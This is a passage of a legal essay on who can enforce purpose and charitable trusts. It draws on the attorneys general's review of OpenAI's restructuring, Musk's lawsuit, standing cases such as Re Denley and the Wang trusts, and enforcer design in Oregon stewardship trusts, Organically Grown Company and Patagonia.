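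An attorney general is unlikely to start this argument while a competent enforcer is in office, and is most likely to do so when the office is empty and the trustees are plainly misusing their power. Someone who learns of the misuse but has no standing to sue can write to the attorney general and explain why the purpose is charitable. Writing the letter takes little effort, but a settlor cannot count on anyone acting on it.

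### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

In 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control over its for-profit business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. The nonprofit is a corporation, not a trust, but Jennings had the same kind of authority over it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in this case were "all of humanity".

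During the review, OpenAI dropped its original plan and agreed instead to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and leave the nonprofit in control. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public benefit. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains California's conditions, and Delaware's overlap heavily with them.

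The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them, using a special class of shares, Class N, much as the newspaper founder's trustees would use theirs. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot be a PBC director but can attend all PBC board meetings and must receive whatever the directors receive.

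Under its agreement with California, OpenAI must also keep the attorney general informed. Its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give twenty-one days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a cut in the rights of its special shares. It must also reimburse the office's reasonable costs of reviewing such a change, including outside experts' fees. Any dispute goes to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

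Few private enforcers have anything comparable, but a settlor could include most of it in the terms of the trust. The newspaper founder, for example, could require her trustees to give the enforcer twenty-one days' notice before selling the share, and to pay for the enforcer's lawyers.

The terms also have gaps. The nonprofit's board may decide to give up its Class N shares, and with them its control. The list of events that require notice does not expressly include this, though it may count as a change of control. Notice gives the attorney general time to object or sue, but no veto. Within a year of the restructuring, only two of the nonprofit's directors had to stay off the PBC's board, so the others could supervise their own decisions. The attorneys general gave the nonprofit's directors strong powers but could not make them want to use them. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public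 Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024, about two months before Delaware's attorney general opened her review. He had co-founded OpenAI and given it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He alleged that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI broke it by becoming a closed, profit-seeking company. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to halt the restructuring. Fortune (2025) reported that she strongly indicated the case would depend on whether the gifts had created a trust. She was inclined to block the plan if they had, but otherwise Musk had no standing.

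In January 2026 the judge ruled that Musk had standing to take his claim to trial, for two related reasons. The Restatement (Third) lets a settlor enforce a charitable trust, although the previous Restatement had expressly excluded settlors. Musk also had a "special interest" because he had kept a right to advise on how the money was used, and there was some evidence that he had attached conditions to it. OpenAI objected that he had given most of the money through intermediaries, which owned it once he paid them. The judge answered that denying standing to such donors would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce.

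She left the question of whether a trust existed for trial. A gift for a specific purpose can create a trust, but a gift for a charity's general purposes does not. Musk argued that he had given the money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open source. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the money came without conditions, so Musk "does not have a charitable trust to enforce" (Michigan Public, 2026).

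The jury did not reach that question because it found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). It had heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for two hours. Musk had three years to bring the claim, so he would lose if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. Musk said he discovered it in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. OpenAI pointed to earlier signs, including a term sheet Altman sent him in 2018 for the for-profit company. The judge accepted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims. Musk had asked for up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit and for the removal of Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case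 against OpenAI*.

The ruling on standing is one trial judge's reading of California law on charitable trusts, so it would not much help a donor to a non-charitable trust in Delaware. The warning about time limits applies more widely. OpenAI changed gradually, and Musk argued that he could not have seen the full extent of the change until 2023. An enforcer may face the same problem if trustees neglect a purpose gradually, and may miss the deadline to sue by waiting until the breach is certain.

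The attorneys general got further because OpenAI wanted their agreement before it restructured, so they could set conditions without proving that anyone had broken a trust. They would have no such leverage over trustees who do nothing and ask for no approval. To act against those trustees, an attorney general has to sue, as Musk did, and prove the breach.

### When the attorney general does not sue

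Mary Katherine Axtell, who died in 1960, left a Missouri farm to be used as a stock ranch and eventually as a place where children could board and learn about farm life. Her will also provided money for the higher education of capable children from two counties. Parents and students representing a class of at least six thousand people later sued the trustee, the Carroll County Trust Company, alleging that it had never run the ranch or paid for anyone's education. The attorney general joined the trustee in asking the courts to dismiss the case.

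In *State ex rel. Nixon v. Hutcherson*, the Missouri Supreme Court agreed unanimously that the families had no standing. A private person can enforce a charitable trust only with a special interest in it, meaning a right to some benefit beyond what the general public receives. A person may have one if the trust's terms give them preference over others or if they belong to a small, identifiable group of beneficiaries. The Axtell families had only a chance that the trustee might choose them, as did thousands of others. The duty to enforce the trust therefore fell on the attorney general, who had just opposed the only lawsuit that the opinion mentions. He may have been defending his office's exclusive role rather than the trustee's record. The ruling left him free to sue but did not oblige him to, and if he didn't, the families could do nothing more in court.

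The same test would exclude almost everyone from enforcing a charitable trust for safe AI. If six thousand children are too large a group, so is humanity, and a person who uses an AI product or fears what it might do has the same interest as everyone else.

Even a close connection to a trust may not give someone standing to enforce it. A Maine museum housed a charitable trust's collection of antique cars, worth $24 million, under agreements that brought it at least $200,000 a year. It sued the trustees, alleging among other things that they had paid themselves too much. In *Seal Cove Auto Museum v. Spinnaker Trust* (2017), a Maine Superior Court judge dismissed the museum's claims. The trust document named the museum only as an example of a place the trustees might support, and the agreements gave it a right to enforce only the agreements themselves. The attorney general had brought her own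 claims against the trustees in the same case, and an earlier complaint from her office had led to the appointment of a co-trustee. Excluding the museum did less harm because the attorney general was acting to enforce the trust.

In *Russell v. Yale University*, reprinted by CALI, students, donors and an heir of the original benefactor tried to stop Yale from demolishing large parts of its divinity school. They argued that people with a special interest should be able to act when the attorney general chooses not to take part, as had happened there. The Connecticut appeal court held that none of them had standing. The result may be different when the attorney general cannot act. The Maine judge discussed an older case about a state park in which private plaintiffs had gone ahead while the attorney general was legally unable to enforce the trust, though the court in that case had left the general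 question open.

Attorneys general often stay out because they lack time and money. Their staff must also handle consumer fraud, crime and other matters. In 1964, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the California Supreme Court let a charity's trustees sue, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. Even for OpenAI, Delaware hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. California made the nonprofit liable for the cost of future reviews, but the trustees of a neglected farm will not volunteer to pay for an investigation into their conduct.

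Politics affects which cases attorneys general pursue and perhaps the terms they agree to. Voters in both Delaware and California elect their attorney general. California's agreement with OpenAI opens with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and the company's commitment to the state. It also requires the same twenty-one days' notice for moving the headquarters out of California as for changing the mission. A private enforcer would have had no reason to ask for notice of a move, because where OpenAI keeps its offices has little to do with whether AGI benefits humanity. None of this proves that the state accepted weaker safeguards in return.

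### Bermuda's last resort

Bermuda has gone further than the American states. Its Trusts (Special Provisions) Act 1989 made non-charitable purpose trusts valid, and the legislature amended it substantially in 1998. The amended Act appears to let the attorney general ask the court to enforce such a trust if nobody else entitled to apply is able and willing. A settlor can therefore choose her own enforcer and expect the attorney general to stay out while that person does the job.

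The details are uncertain. Keith Robinson's *Purpose trusts* calls the Act's terms surprisingly brief for such a large departure from the common law. His *Enforcement of purpose trusts in Bermuda* (2015) discusses a bitterly contested case in which the courts had to work out who could enforce a purpose trust, and finds that many questions remain unanswered. The attorney general must also find out that a trust needs help. Mondaq's *The offshore purpose trust* describes a rule, apparently from before the 1998 amendment, that required trustees to keep a trust's records open to the attorney general or face criminal penalties. Without a rule like this, a power of last resort is of little use, because the trustees of a forgotten trust are the people least likely to report it.

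Bermuda's rule would appeal to an American state because a public official could act when nobody else did, whereas the UTC leaves open who may even ask a court for a new enforcer. Trustees who knew that an official could step in would also have less to gain from a vacancy in the enforcer's post. The main objections are cost and politics. An attorney general's office too busy to pursue a children's charity should not have to litigate over graves and pets. And if the newspaper trust lost its enforcer, the rule would let the attorney general, who is an elected politician in most American states, sue the trustees of a newspaper that reports on politicians.

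A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. A legislature could require trustees to notify the attorney general when the enforcer's office falls vacant, and let the attorney general ask a court to fill it at the trust's expense. The new enforcer, not the state, would then decide whether to sue. The public would pay very little, and no politician would control a lawsuit over a newspaper's independence or an AI company's mission. Until a state adopts such a rule, a founder can name the attorney general as enforcer of last resort, but no attorney general has to accept the appointment.

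## Checking whether settlors, co-trustees, heirs or affected people can sue

If a purpose trust has no working enforcer and the attorney general does not intervene, someone else connected with the trust may still want to go to court. The settlor may be unhappy with the trustees, or one trustee with the others. The trustees may have stopped work that other people benefit from, or the settlor's relatives may want the property back. The law treats these people very differently. The relatives often have the clearest right to sue, but they are also the most likely to want the trust to fail.

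### The settlor

At common law, the settlor of a private trust cannot sue the trustees merely because she created it. She must also be a trustee or beneficiary, or have reserved a right to sue in the trust's terms. This rule applies to the newspaper founder even though she knows better than anyone what she meant by independence.

Section 706 of the Uniform Trust Code (UTC) relaxes this rule a little by letting the settlor, like an enforcer, ask a court to remove a trustee. According to the drafters' comments, this gives her no right to reports or other information, so she may struggle to prove a breach. Like Delaware, Bermuda lets a settlor sue to enforce a purpose trust unless a contrary intention appears, according to Mondaq. Elsewhere, the settlor's simplest option is to name herself as the first enforcer and to name successors.

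A settlor usually wants the trustees to carry out the purpose, but she may change her mind. Suppose a newspaper's founder falls out with her editor ten years later and decides that a party donor would run the paper better. She could threaten to sue the trustees for misreading her wishes. The trust document should prevail over her new opinion, but the trustees might give in to avoid a lawsuit. In many UTC states, her right to any surplus would also give her a financial motive to attack the trust.

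A company that creates a trust to choose its own directors is a settlor that will not die, but it has a conflict of interest. Its directors would decide whether to sue the trustees, who decide whether those directors keep their seats.

### A dissenting co-trustee

A trustee can normally sue co-trustees she disagrees with, and is sometimes required to. Section 703 of the UTC lets trustees who cannot agree unanimously act by majority. But each trustee must take reasonable care to prevent a co-trustee from committing a serious breach of trust, and to make the co-trustee remedy any serious breach already committed.

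Suppose two of three trustees vote to sell the newspaper share cheaply to a friend. The code protects an outvoted trustee who gives notice of her dissent and then goes along with the majority, but not if the action is a serious breach, as this sale would be. The third trustee therefore has to try to stop it, in court if necessary, or risk having to compensate the trust herself. Section 812 gives a new trustee a similar duty to pursue a former trustee for breaches the new one knows about, so replacing even a sole trustee can produce a plaintiff.

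A dissenting trustee is in many ways the best claimant because she sees the records, knows how her colleagues voted, and has a reason to uphold the purpose, since she could be liable herself. However, the duty covers only serious breaches, which probably include ignoring the share for five years but not missing one shareholders' meeting. A clause that excuses the trustees from liability for neglect also weakens her reason to act, and no trustee will complain if all of them are equally idle.

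A founder who appoints a single company as trustee loses this safeguard. The company's directors may disagree with one another, but they are not co-trustees, so the duty to restrain a co-trustee does not apply to them.

### Employees and their sports ground

The main authority for letting people who benefit from a purpose trust sue is Re Denley's Trust Deed (reported in 1969), an English case about a company sports ground. Trustees held land in Gloucestershire for the company's employees and anyone else the trustees chose to admit. The case summary *In re Denley's Trust Deed* explains that the land was to go to a Cheltenham hospital if fewer than three-quarters of the workforce paid a subscription of twopence a week, if nobody needed the sports ground any more, or if the company went into liquidation. The company argued that the trust was invalid because the beneficiaries were uncertain.

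Mr Justice Goff disagreed. There were several hundred employees and the workforce kept changing, but a court could always find out who belonged to it. The deed also entitled the employees to use the land. They could therefore ask a court to stop the trustees from misusing the land, or to order the trustees to open it if they did nothing.

Goff also suggested that a trust could be valid if it was "directly or indirectly for the benefit" of individuals, unless their benefit was too indirect or intangible to give them standing. He gave no examples. On a generous reading, his remark could help reporters at the founder's newspaper, and perhaps its subscribers.

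Wilde (2023) argues against reading so much into *Re Denley*. In his view, the employees were ordinary beneficiaries whose right was limited to using the land in a particular way. Calling them mere enforcers of a purpose would not rescue any trust that was otherwise invalid, and it might deprive them of rights that beneficiaries have, such as compensation for a breach. Wilde thinks Goff's reference to indirect benefits was probably to people whom the deed names but who receive something less tangible than money, such as club members.

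Wilde relies partly on Shaw v Lawless, an 1838 appeal to the House of Lords. Lord Cottenham imagined a father whose will asks for his son to attend a particular school. The schoolmaster would gain from this but could not enforce it, because the father meant to benefit the boy. Wilde also quotes the trusts scholar James Penner, who compares the rule to the contract law rule that keeps outsiders from suing on other people's agreements. American law makes the same distinction. Under section 48 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a person who benefits only incidentally from a trust is not a beneficiary.

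There are also practical objections. Wilde imagines a trust to persuade people in the English town of Reading to adopt a political viewpoint. A parliamentary candidate who shares that viewpoint would benefit, but might never hear of the trust. If several candidates did hear of it, each would want the money spent in a different part of town.

Simon Gardner, whom Wilde also quotes, takes a more generous view of clubs. He would treat members as sufficiently interested in a trust for their club's purposes even if their interest is purely altruistic. If that reasoning applied outside clubs, a loyal subscriber could presumably enforce the newspaper trust. Wilde's reading seems safer, since Goff stressed both that the deed entitled the employees to use the land and that the class had to be ascertainable.

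Under the founder's original trust, her reporters are in much the same position as the schoolmaster. She could improve their position by entitling every journalist on the staff to have the trustees use the share to keep political parties out of the newsroom. A court might then treat the journalists like the employees in Denley. But they would also have their own interests, and if the newspaper were close to bankruptcy and a party donor offered to save it, many of them might prefer their jobs to its independence.

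### Why humanity cannot sue

The employees could sue because the deed gave a direct benefit to a group of manageable size. In *R v District Auditor, ex parte West Yorkshire Metropolitan County Council* (1986), the trust failed because the group was too large. The council was about to be abolished and tried to leave money in trust for "any or all or some of the inhabitants" of the county. ITPA lists the four permitted uses: economic development to relieve unemployment and poverty, help with youth and community problems, support for ethnic and minority groups, and informing influential people about the effects of abolishing the council.

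Lord Justice Lloyd was willing to assume that a court could decide who counted as an inhabitant, but he held the trust "quite simply unworkable" because it had as many as two and a half million potential beneficiaries. It also failed as a purpose trust because its purposes were not charitable.

A trust for "humanity" would pass the first of those tests, because nobody will dispute whether a plaintiff is human. But the class is more than three thousand times larger than the population of West Yorkshire. Size alone does not always invalidate a trust. Pension trusts often have large and changing memberships, but their rules set out what each member is owed. A trust to develop AI for humanity's benefit contains no such entitlements. One member of the class could sue because the company was releasing models too quickly, and another because it was withholding a model that might help cure her disease.

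None of this invalidates a Delaware purpose trust, which needs no beneficiaries. But being human is not enough to give someone standing to enforce one, much as the special-interest test keeps the general public from enforcing charities. Bermuda's statute appears more open. Mondaq lists "any other person with sufficient interest" among those who may ask the court to enforce a purpose trust. A reporter would have a stronger claim to a sufficient interest than a reader, though the phrase gives a judge little guidance on who qualifies.

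### Heirs and others who would take the property

If a purpose trust is void, or if the settlor never validly transferred property to it, the trustees generally hold that property for the settlor or her estate. Her heirs can sue even though the trust has no beneficiary, because they claim the property as their own. They don't need to prove what the purpose requires or that the trustees have neglected it.

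Heirs also want the opposite of what an enforcer wants, because they gain if the trust fails. Suppose the founder's nephew proves that she lacked the mental capacity to sign the trust document. He would inherit the share and could then sell it to a political party. His lawsuit might expose misconduct by the trustees, but the newspaper would still lose its protection. Someone who would receive the property under the trust's own terms can have the same motive. For example, the Cheltenham hospital in Re Denley stood to gain if the employees lost interest in sport.

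The Wang family's litigation in Bermuda shows the extent to which heirs can sue over a purpose trust. The brothers YC and YT Wang built the Formosa Plastics Group into one of Taiwan's largest businesses, and they had seventeen children between them. On the same day in May 2001, they set up two Bermuda trusts. The Global Resource Trust was for their descendants. The Wang Family Trust, despite its name, was a purpose trust from which no family member could benefit. Its aims included the continued growth of the business and "improving the standard of living for mankind".

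In 2005 the trustee of the descendants' trust decided that the family no longer needed the trust, because the brothers' children would inherit large shareholdings anyway. The trustee used its power to add or exclude "any person" as a potential recipient to add the trustee of the purpose trust and exclude every descendant, and it transferred all the assets to the purpose trust's trustee. Four of the trustee company's five directors were the brothers' children, so they also excluded themselves. The shareholding was worth about US$90 million in 2001 and later rose to about US$560 million.

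YC's eldest son, Winston Wong, sued in 2018, and another family member, Riley Wong, joined him in 2019. They sued on their interests under the descendants' trust, not as enforcers of the purpose trust. Under the descendants' trust, they might receive payments during its hundred-year life and would share whatever was left if they were alive at the end. They won at first instance, lost on appeal, and won again in the Privy Council in December 2022, in *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022).

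The judges accepted that the power was worded widely enough to let the trustee add the trustee of a purpose trust, and that this could sometimes be proper, for example to meet a beneficiary's moral obligation. But a trustee must use a power for the purpose for which the settlor gave it. The judges concluded that this power existed to further the descendants' interests, based on the whole document and the fact that the brothers had created a separate purpose trust on the same day. Using the power to exclude all the descendants was improper, even if the directors had acted in good faith and followed the brothers' wishes, so the transfer was void. Nobody had asked the Privy Council to decide whether the purpose trust was valid, but the trust lost its claim to the US$560 million.

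The brothers' change of mind did not save the transfer. Both sides accepted that trustees may consider a settlor's later wishes when deciding how to use a power, but that those wishes cannot change the power's purpose. The same reasoning should protect the newspaper trust if the founder starts to favour a party donor.

In a much larger case, Winston Wong and his cousin Tony Wang challenged five purpose trusts directly. They sued as administrators of their fathers' estates to recover the trusts' assets, worth at least US$14 billion, and distribute them to the heirs. They argued, among other things, that their fathers had misunderstood what they were creating, that Bermuda law did not allow a trust to mix charitable and non-charitable purposes, and that the purposes were too uncertain. In *Wong Wen Young v Grand View PTC Limited et al* (2022), Assistant Justice Ian Kawaley of the Supreme Court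 of Bermuda rejected almost all of these claims.

The judge upheld one substantial claim, setting aside the transfer of YC's half of the assets that went into the last of the trusts in 2013. YC had died more than four years earlier, and the authority to deal with his half had passed to his estate. According to Serle Court's *Annual Case Review 2022*, the judgment then went to the Bermuda Court of Appeal.

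Winston Wong testified that he would give his share to charity after paying his legal fees, and the judge thought a deep sense of family injustice had helped drive him to sue. The relatives who defended the trusts were acting against their own financial interest. Whatever the plaintiffs' motives, winning would have ended the trusts and left the other heirs free to keep their shares.

Neither lawsuit was about whether the trustees were carrying out the purposes, and it is hard to say who would have brought such a claim. *Wong v. Grand view & others* (2022), by Baker McKenzie, which represented Winston Wong, reports that the family members who ran the trustee companies also served as enforcers and protectors. The brothers had died. An excluded relative might have argued that he had a "sufficient interest" under Bermuda's statute, but the relatives most willing to litigate were trying to get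 rid of the trusts.

Founders can make such attacks harder. YC's heirs could argue that he had made a mistake because he took no independent legal advice and could not read the trust documents, which were in English. The newspaper founder should take advice personally and keep a record of it. She should also choose who receives the share if the trust fails. A press-freedom charity has less reason than her nephew to want the trust to fail, although any recipient would gain something if it did.

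### Claimants created by the trust document or a contract

A settlor who finds none of these people suitable can give someone else a right to sue. Where the law recognises enforcers, the simplest way is to name them in the trust document. The founder could provide that any three journalists with five years' service may together enforce the trust. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives certain groups of the company's stockholders the right to enforce it.

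Canadian settlors have less freedom. In 2016, Gillen proposed changing the law so that settlors could name enforcers for every kind of express trust and courts could grant standing to others. The settlor's choice of enforcer also matters. Stockholders can afford lawyers and will notice if the trustees damage the business, but they have less reason to complain when the trustees neglect a purpose that reduces profits.

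A separate contract can help even where trust law gives the claimant no standing. Suppose the trustees promise the newspaper's staff association two months' notice before selling the share. If they break the promise, the association can sue for breach of contract without showing that it is a beneficiary or an enforcer. But it can enforce only what the trustees promised, so a promise of notice would not let it make them vote. The car museum in Maine faced the same limit, because its agreements with a charitable trust gave it no right to enforce the trust itself.

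Damages, the usual remedy for breach of contract, also do little to protect a purpose. The association may lose no money when the newspaper gives up its independence, so a court might award it almost nothing. A large award could make matters worse, because section 1010 of the UTC allows a claim on a contract that a trustee properly made for the trust to be paid from the trust's property, and here the only property is the share. The contract should therefore provide for a court order to perform the promise or to block a sale. A judge may still refuse such an order, and is unlikely to make trustees keep a promise if doing so would break the trust.

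The parties to a contract can usually change or cancel it by agreement. The staff association has no fiduciary duty to protect the newspaper's independence unless it has accepted one, so it could give up its rights in return for a pay rise. If the founder is the other party, her rights will normally pass to her estate when she dies, and the executor may be the nephew who wants the share. She can guard against both problems by making the contract with an organisation that shares the trust's purpose and forbidding the trustees to amend or cancel it without the enforcer's consent.

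## Appointing an enforcer, in the trust document or through a court

The newspaper founder should name an enforcer in the trust document, because attorneys general, heirs and loyal readers can't be relied on to sue. Under section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code, one sentence is enough to make the appointment. But if the document includes nothing more about the role, the enforcer will have no budget or successor, and perhaps no duty to act.

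### An individual, an institution or a committee

An individual enforcer costs least and may know the purpose best. The founder's retired deputy editor would recognise a political party's candidate for the board much sooner than a bank would. But he will eventually die or lose interest, and the trust may last a century. Susan Gary, a law professor who helped draft Oregon's statute on purpose trusts that own companies, adds in *The Oregon Stewardship Trust* (2025) that one person may not reflect the wishes of everyone with a stake in a business.

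A bank or trust company can continue as enforcer when individual staff leave, but Gary doubts that even a bank with a strong trust department would be the ideal overseer of a business. Banks are skilled at reading accounts, and the accounts of a trust that holds one share show very little. A press-freedom charity would understand the newspaper better, but its next director may have other priorities, and it could be slow to complain if the newspaper had given it money.

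A committee of enforcers survives the death of any one member, and trustees would find it harder to befriend all the members. Organically Grown Company (OGC), an Oregon produce distributor that came under a purpose trust in 2018, had four enforcers at the end of 2022. An even number is awkward because under Oregon's default rule, which lets a majority of the enforcers act, two doubters out of four could block a lawsuit. The founder might instead appoint three people, let any one of them demand documents, and require two votes to go to court. A trust that looks after a cat needs only one enforcer, such as a conscientious neighbour.

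### Independence from the trustees, the founder and the company

An enforcer who depends on the trustees for her income is unlikely to sue them. Under Oregon Revised Statutes' *ORS 130.193 Stewardship trust*, a trust that holds a business has a trustee, one or more enforcers, and a stewardship committee of at least three people, who normally decide how to vote the company's shares. To avoid the most obvious conflicts, the section bars trustees from both other offices and enforcers from the committee. But it has no rule against appointing the company's lawyer, the chief executive's brother, or an employee whom the board can dismiss, so a settlor has to exclude these people herself.

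A founder should also hesitate before appointing herself enforcer, because the role may carry a tax risk. In ACTEC Foundation's *Patagonia Purpose Trusts*, a podcast for trust lawyers, Gary warns about founders who give shares to a purpose trust and keep a say in directing it. Under section 2036 of the Internal Revenue Code, the tax authorities might decide that these founders had kept an interest in the shares, which could then count towards their taxable estates. Gary was discussing seats on the committee that directs the trustee. An enforcer who can only sue has less control, but a founder should still get tax advice before taking the role.

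An enforcer with no ties to the company may know too little about it to spot a problem. According to Organically Grown Company's *Report for Friends of OGC* (2023), Kate Danaher joined its enforcers in November 2022. She had been chief lending officer at RSF Social Finance, which helped to finance the move to trust ownership, and had championed that deal. Someone with her background understands the company's finances and believes in its structure, but would be less well placed to judge a complaint that the financing itself had harmed the trust's purpose.

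Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published a proposal to bar everyone who holds office in a trust from receiving distributions from it. Such a ban would stop trustees from buying an enforcer's silence with a grant. It should still allow enforcers a fee, or few people would take the job.

### A power to sue or a duty to enforce

Unlike section 409, Oregon's statute makes enforcement a duty. Each enforcer of a stewardship trust "shall enforce the purpose and the terms of the trust" and must act as a fiduciary. According to Gary, South Dakota also makes the enforcer of a purpose trust a fiduciary.

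If an enforcer has a duty to act, a court has a reason to remove her or hold her liable when she ignores the trustees' failure to vote the trust's shares for five years. The duty can also deter good candidates and encourage those who accept the role to sue over trifles to protect themselves. For example, if a snowstorm keeps the trustees from one shareholders' meeting, a lawsuit would probably cost the trust more than the missed vote did.

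The founder can avoid both problems by requiring the enforcer to monitor the trustees while leaving the enforcer some discretion over when to sue. The trust document could require the enforcer to review the trustees' votes every year, look into credible complaints, and record the reasons for any decision not to act on a breach. A court could easily tell whether the enforcer had done these things. An enforcer with no file for last year has broken this duty even if the trustees did nothing wrong.

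Oregon's lawmakers had a more passive role in mind. In *Description of roles in a Stewardship Trust as described in HB 2598* (2019), a table from the office of Representative Julie Fahey, who sponsored the bill, the enforcer acts "in the rare event of a dispute". OGC likewise expects its enforcers to act "in rare cases of a grievance". Lawsuits should be rare, but an enforcer who waits for a dispute depends on somebody else to notice the breach, and with a purpose trust there is usually nobody else watching for one.

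### What the enforcer can see

An Oregon stewardship committee must report to the trustee and the enforcers at least once a year on the trust's receipts, payments, property and liabilities. It must also tell the enforcers whatever they need to know to protect the trust's purpose. By contrast, Gary reports that South Dakota's statute requires no filings, reports or accounts for a purpose trust unless a court orders them. An enforcer who relies on that statute alone therefore has a fiduciary duty but receives very little information.

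An enforcer with generous rights against the trustees may still have none against the company. If the newspaper's directors quietly let a political party vet its election coverage, the trustees may not know about it and so couldn't tell the enforcer. While the founder still controls the company, she can have it promise by contract to send its board papers to the trustees and the enforcer.

She should also tell the staff how to reach the enforcer. Fahey's office listed hearing stakeholders' grievances as one of the enforcer's functions, but ORS 130.193 contains no complaints procedure. A reporter who has seen the party's edits is a far better source than the annual accounts, but she can take them to the enforcer only if she knows there is one.

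### Pay, a litigation budget and indemnity

South Dakota entitles an enforcer to compensation unless the trust agreement provides otherwise. ORS 130.193 has no rule on compensation, so a careful settlor in Oregon will write one. A modest annual fee makes it reasonable to expect annual work. The money should come from a source that neither the trustees nor the company's directors can cut off, which is difficult for the newspaper trust because its only asset pays no dividend. The founder could put cash into the trust at the start, or have the company promise a fixed yearly sum. A payment set by the board each year would be less secure, because the directors have the most to fear from an enforcer and could reduce it.

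An enforcer needs a separate reserve for lawsuits. Trustees can normally pay the proper costs of defending themselves from trust property, while an enforcer may have to pay first and ask a court for reimbursement. The founder can set aside a sum for lawyers and accountants that only the enforcer may spend. To prevent waste, she might require the enforcer to get a written opinion from an independent lawyer before suing.

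An enforcer who sues in good faith and loses also needs protection. The trust document can promise her an indemnity, meaning that the trust will cover her costs and liabilities unless she acted dishonestly or recklessly. But an indemnity from a trust without cash is worth little, so she may need insurance too. JD Supra's *What Is a Purpose Trust?* recommends separate policies for the trustees and the enforcer. Liability policies often exclude claims that one insured person brings against another, so under a shared policy the insurer might refuse to cover an enforcer's suit against the trustees.

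### Term, removal and succession

A fixed term forces someone to reconsider the appointment before the enforcer becomes too comfortable with the trustees. But if she can be reappointed, she may try to please whoever makes that decision. A longer, non-renewable term, perhaps eight years, avoids that temptation, but the trust loses even a good enforcer when the term ends.

Oregon's default rule on removal gives enforcers little protection from the stewardship committee they are supposed to watch. Unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, the committee can remove an enforcer "with or without cause" after giving notice to the enforcers. Notice gives the enforcer some chance to go to court first, but the statute sets no minimum period. Gary points out that the committee cannot choose the replacement unless the trust's terms allow it, and she favours a separate process for naming successors.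 This limit keeps the committee from appointing a friend, but the committee can still leave the office vacant when an enforcer is needed.

An enforcer could threaten a lawsuit to extract money or impose her own politics on the newspaper, so someone must be able to remove her. The founder could give that power to a court or an outside charity, and limit the grounds for removal to conflicts of interest, incapacity and persistent neglect.

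Once the successors named in the document run out, an outside body can choose new ones. An Oregon enforcer may resign on thirty days' notice to the trustee, the committee and the other enforcers, which leaves little time for a search. A clause that keeps a resigning enforcer in office until her successor accepts would prevent a vacancy in that case, but not when an enforcer dies.

### Who watches whom in Oregon and at Organically Grown Company

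In an Oregon stewardship trust, the committee holds most of the power. By default it votes the shares, so it can choose the company's directors, and it can replace the trustee. The trustee must follow the committee's directions unless they are manifestly contrary to the trust's terms or he knows they would cause a serious breach of fiduciary duty. Because he is liable only for wilful misconduct, he has little reason to examine the directions closely.

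The enforcer is the main check on the committee and has some influence even without suing. By default, the committee cannot modify or end the trust unless every enforcer agrees. If the committee falls below three members and the trust's terms provide no way to fill the vacancy, the enforcers can fill it by unanimous agreement. The arrangement doesn't need a large staff. OPB's *Can a business be owned by its purpose?* (2024) describes Sundance, an Oregon grocer with fewer than ninety employees, whose trust has three committee members, a trustee and one enforcer.

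The Organically Grown Company (OGC) trust came before the Oregon statute and inspired it. The company's lawyers chose Delaware law in 2018 because Oregon's version of section 409 then limited a purpose trust to ninety years and let a court remove surplus property from it. OGC's "trust protector committee" does the work of Oregon's stewardship committee. It appoints the company's board, according to the *OGC Board of Governors FAQ*. Employees, farmers, customers, community allies and investors elect the committee's members.

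These elections give many people a reason to pay attention, but the company has some influence over who votes. Gary reports that to vote, an employee must have three years' service, pass a written test on the company's governance and mission, and be approved by the board or the committee. The board may therefore help choose the voters who elect the committee that appoints the board. The enforcers are not part of this circular process, and OGC publishes their names, so a farmer with a complaint can at least find out whom to approach.

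### Who watches whom at Patagonia

A much smaller group guides the trust that controls Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company. In September 2022 the family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, gave all the voting stock to the Patagonia Purpose Trust and all the nonvoting stock, 98 per cent of the total, to the Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit. Patagonia said in *Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is “going purpose* (2022) that the family would guide the trust, and elect and oversee the company's board. Family members would also sit on that board and guide the Collective's philanthropy. When Barrett (2022), in *Patagonia’s founding family gave away company profits*, asked who would choose future directors, the company repeated that the family would guide the trust.

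Fast Company Middle East's *Patagonia reinvents itself again* reported that Patagonia's trust has an independent "Protector" with power to monitor and enforce its purpose. Despite the title, this person does an enforcer's job, whereas OGC's "protectors" run the trust. Neither Patagonia's press release nor the questions and answers accompanying Chouinard (2022), *Earth is now our only shareholder*, mention the office. An employee who thought the company had abandoned its values would not learn from either document whom to tell. The documents also don't explain who pays the protector or who can dismiss him.

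Patagonia argued that the trust has no financial incentive to drift from its purpose, because it has no individual beneficiaries and can never sell the stock. But people can neglect a purpose without a financial incentive, and money can leave a company in other ways. The Fast Company article raised the possibility that "reinvesting in the business" might come to mean large pay rises for senior managers. The Holdfast Collective would lose most from that, since it receives 98 per cent of any dividend. But Patagonia's board sets the dividend, and the same family guides both the Collective and the trust.

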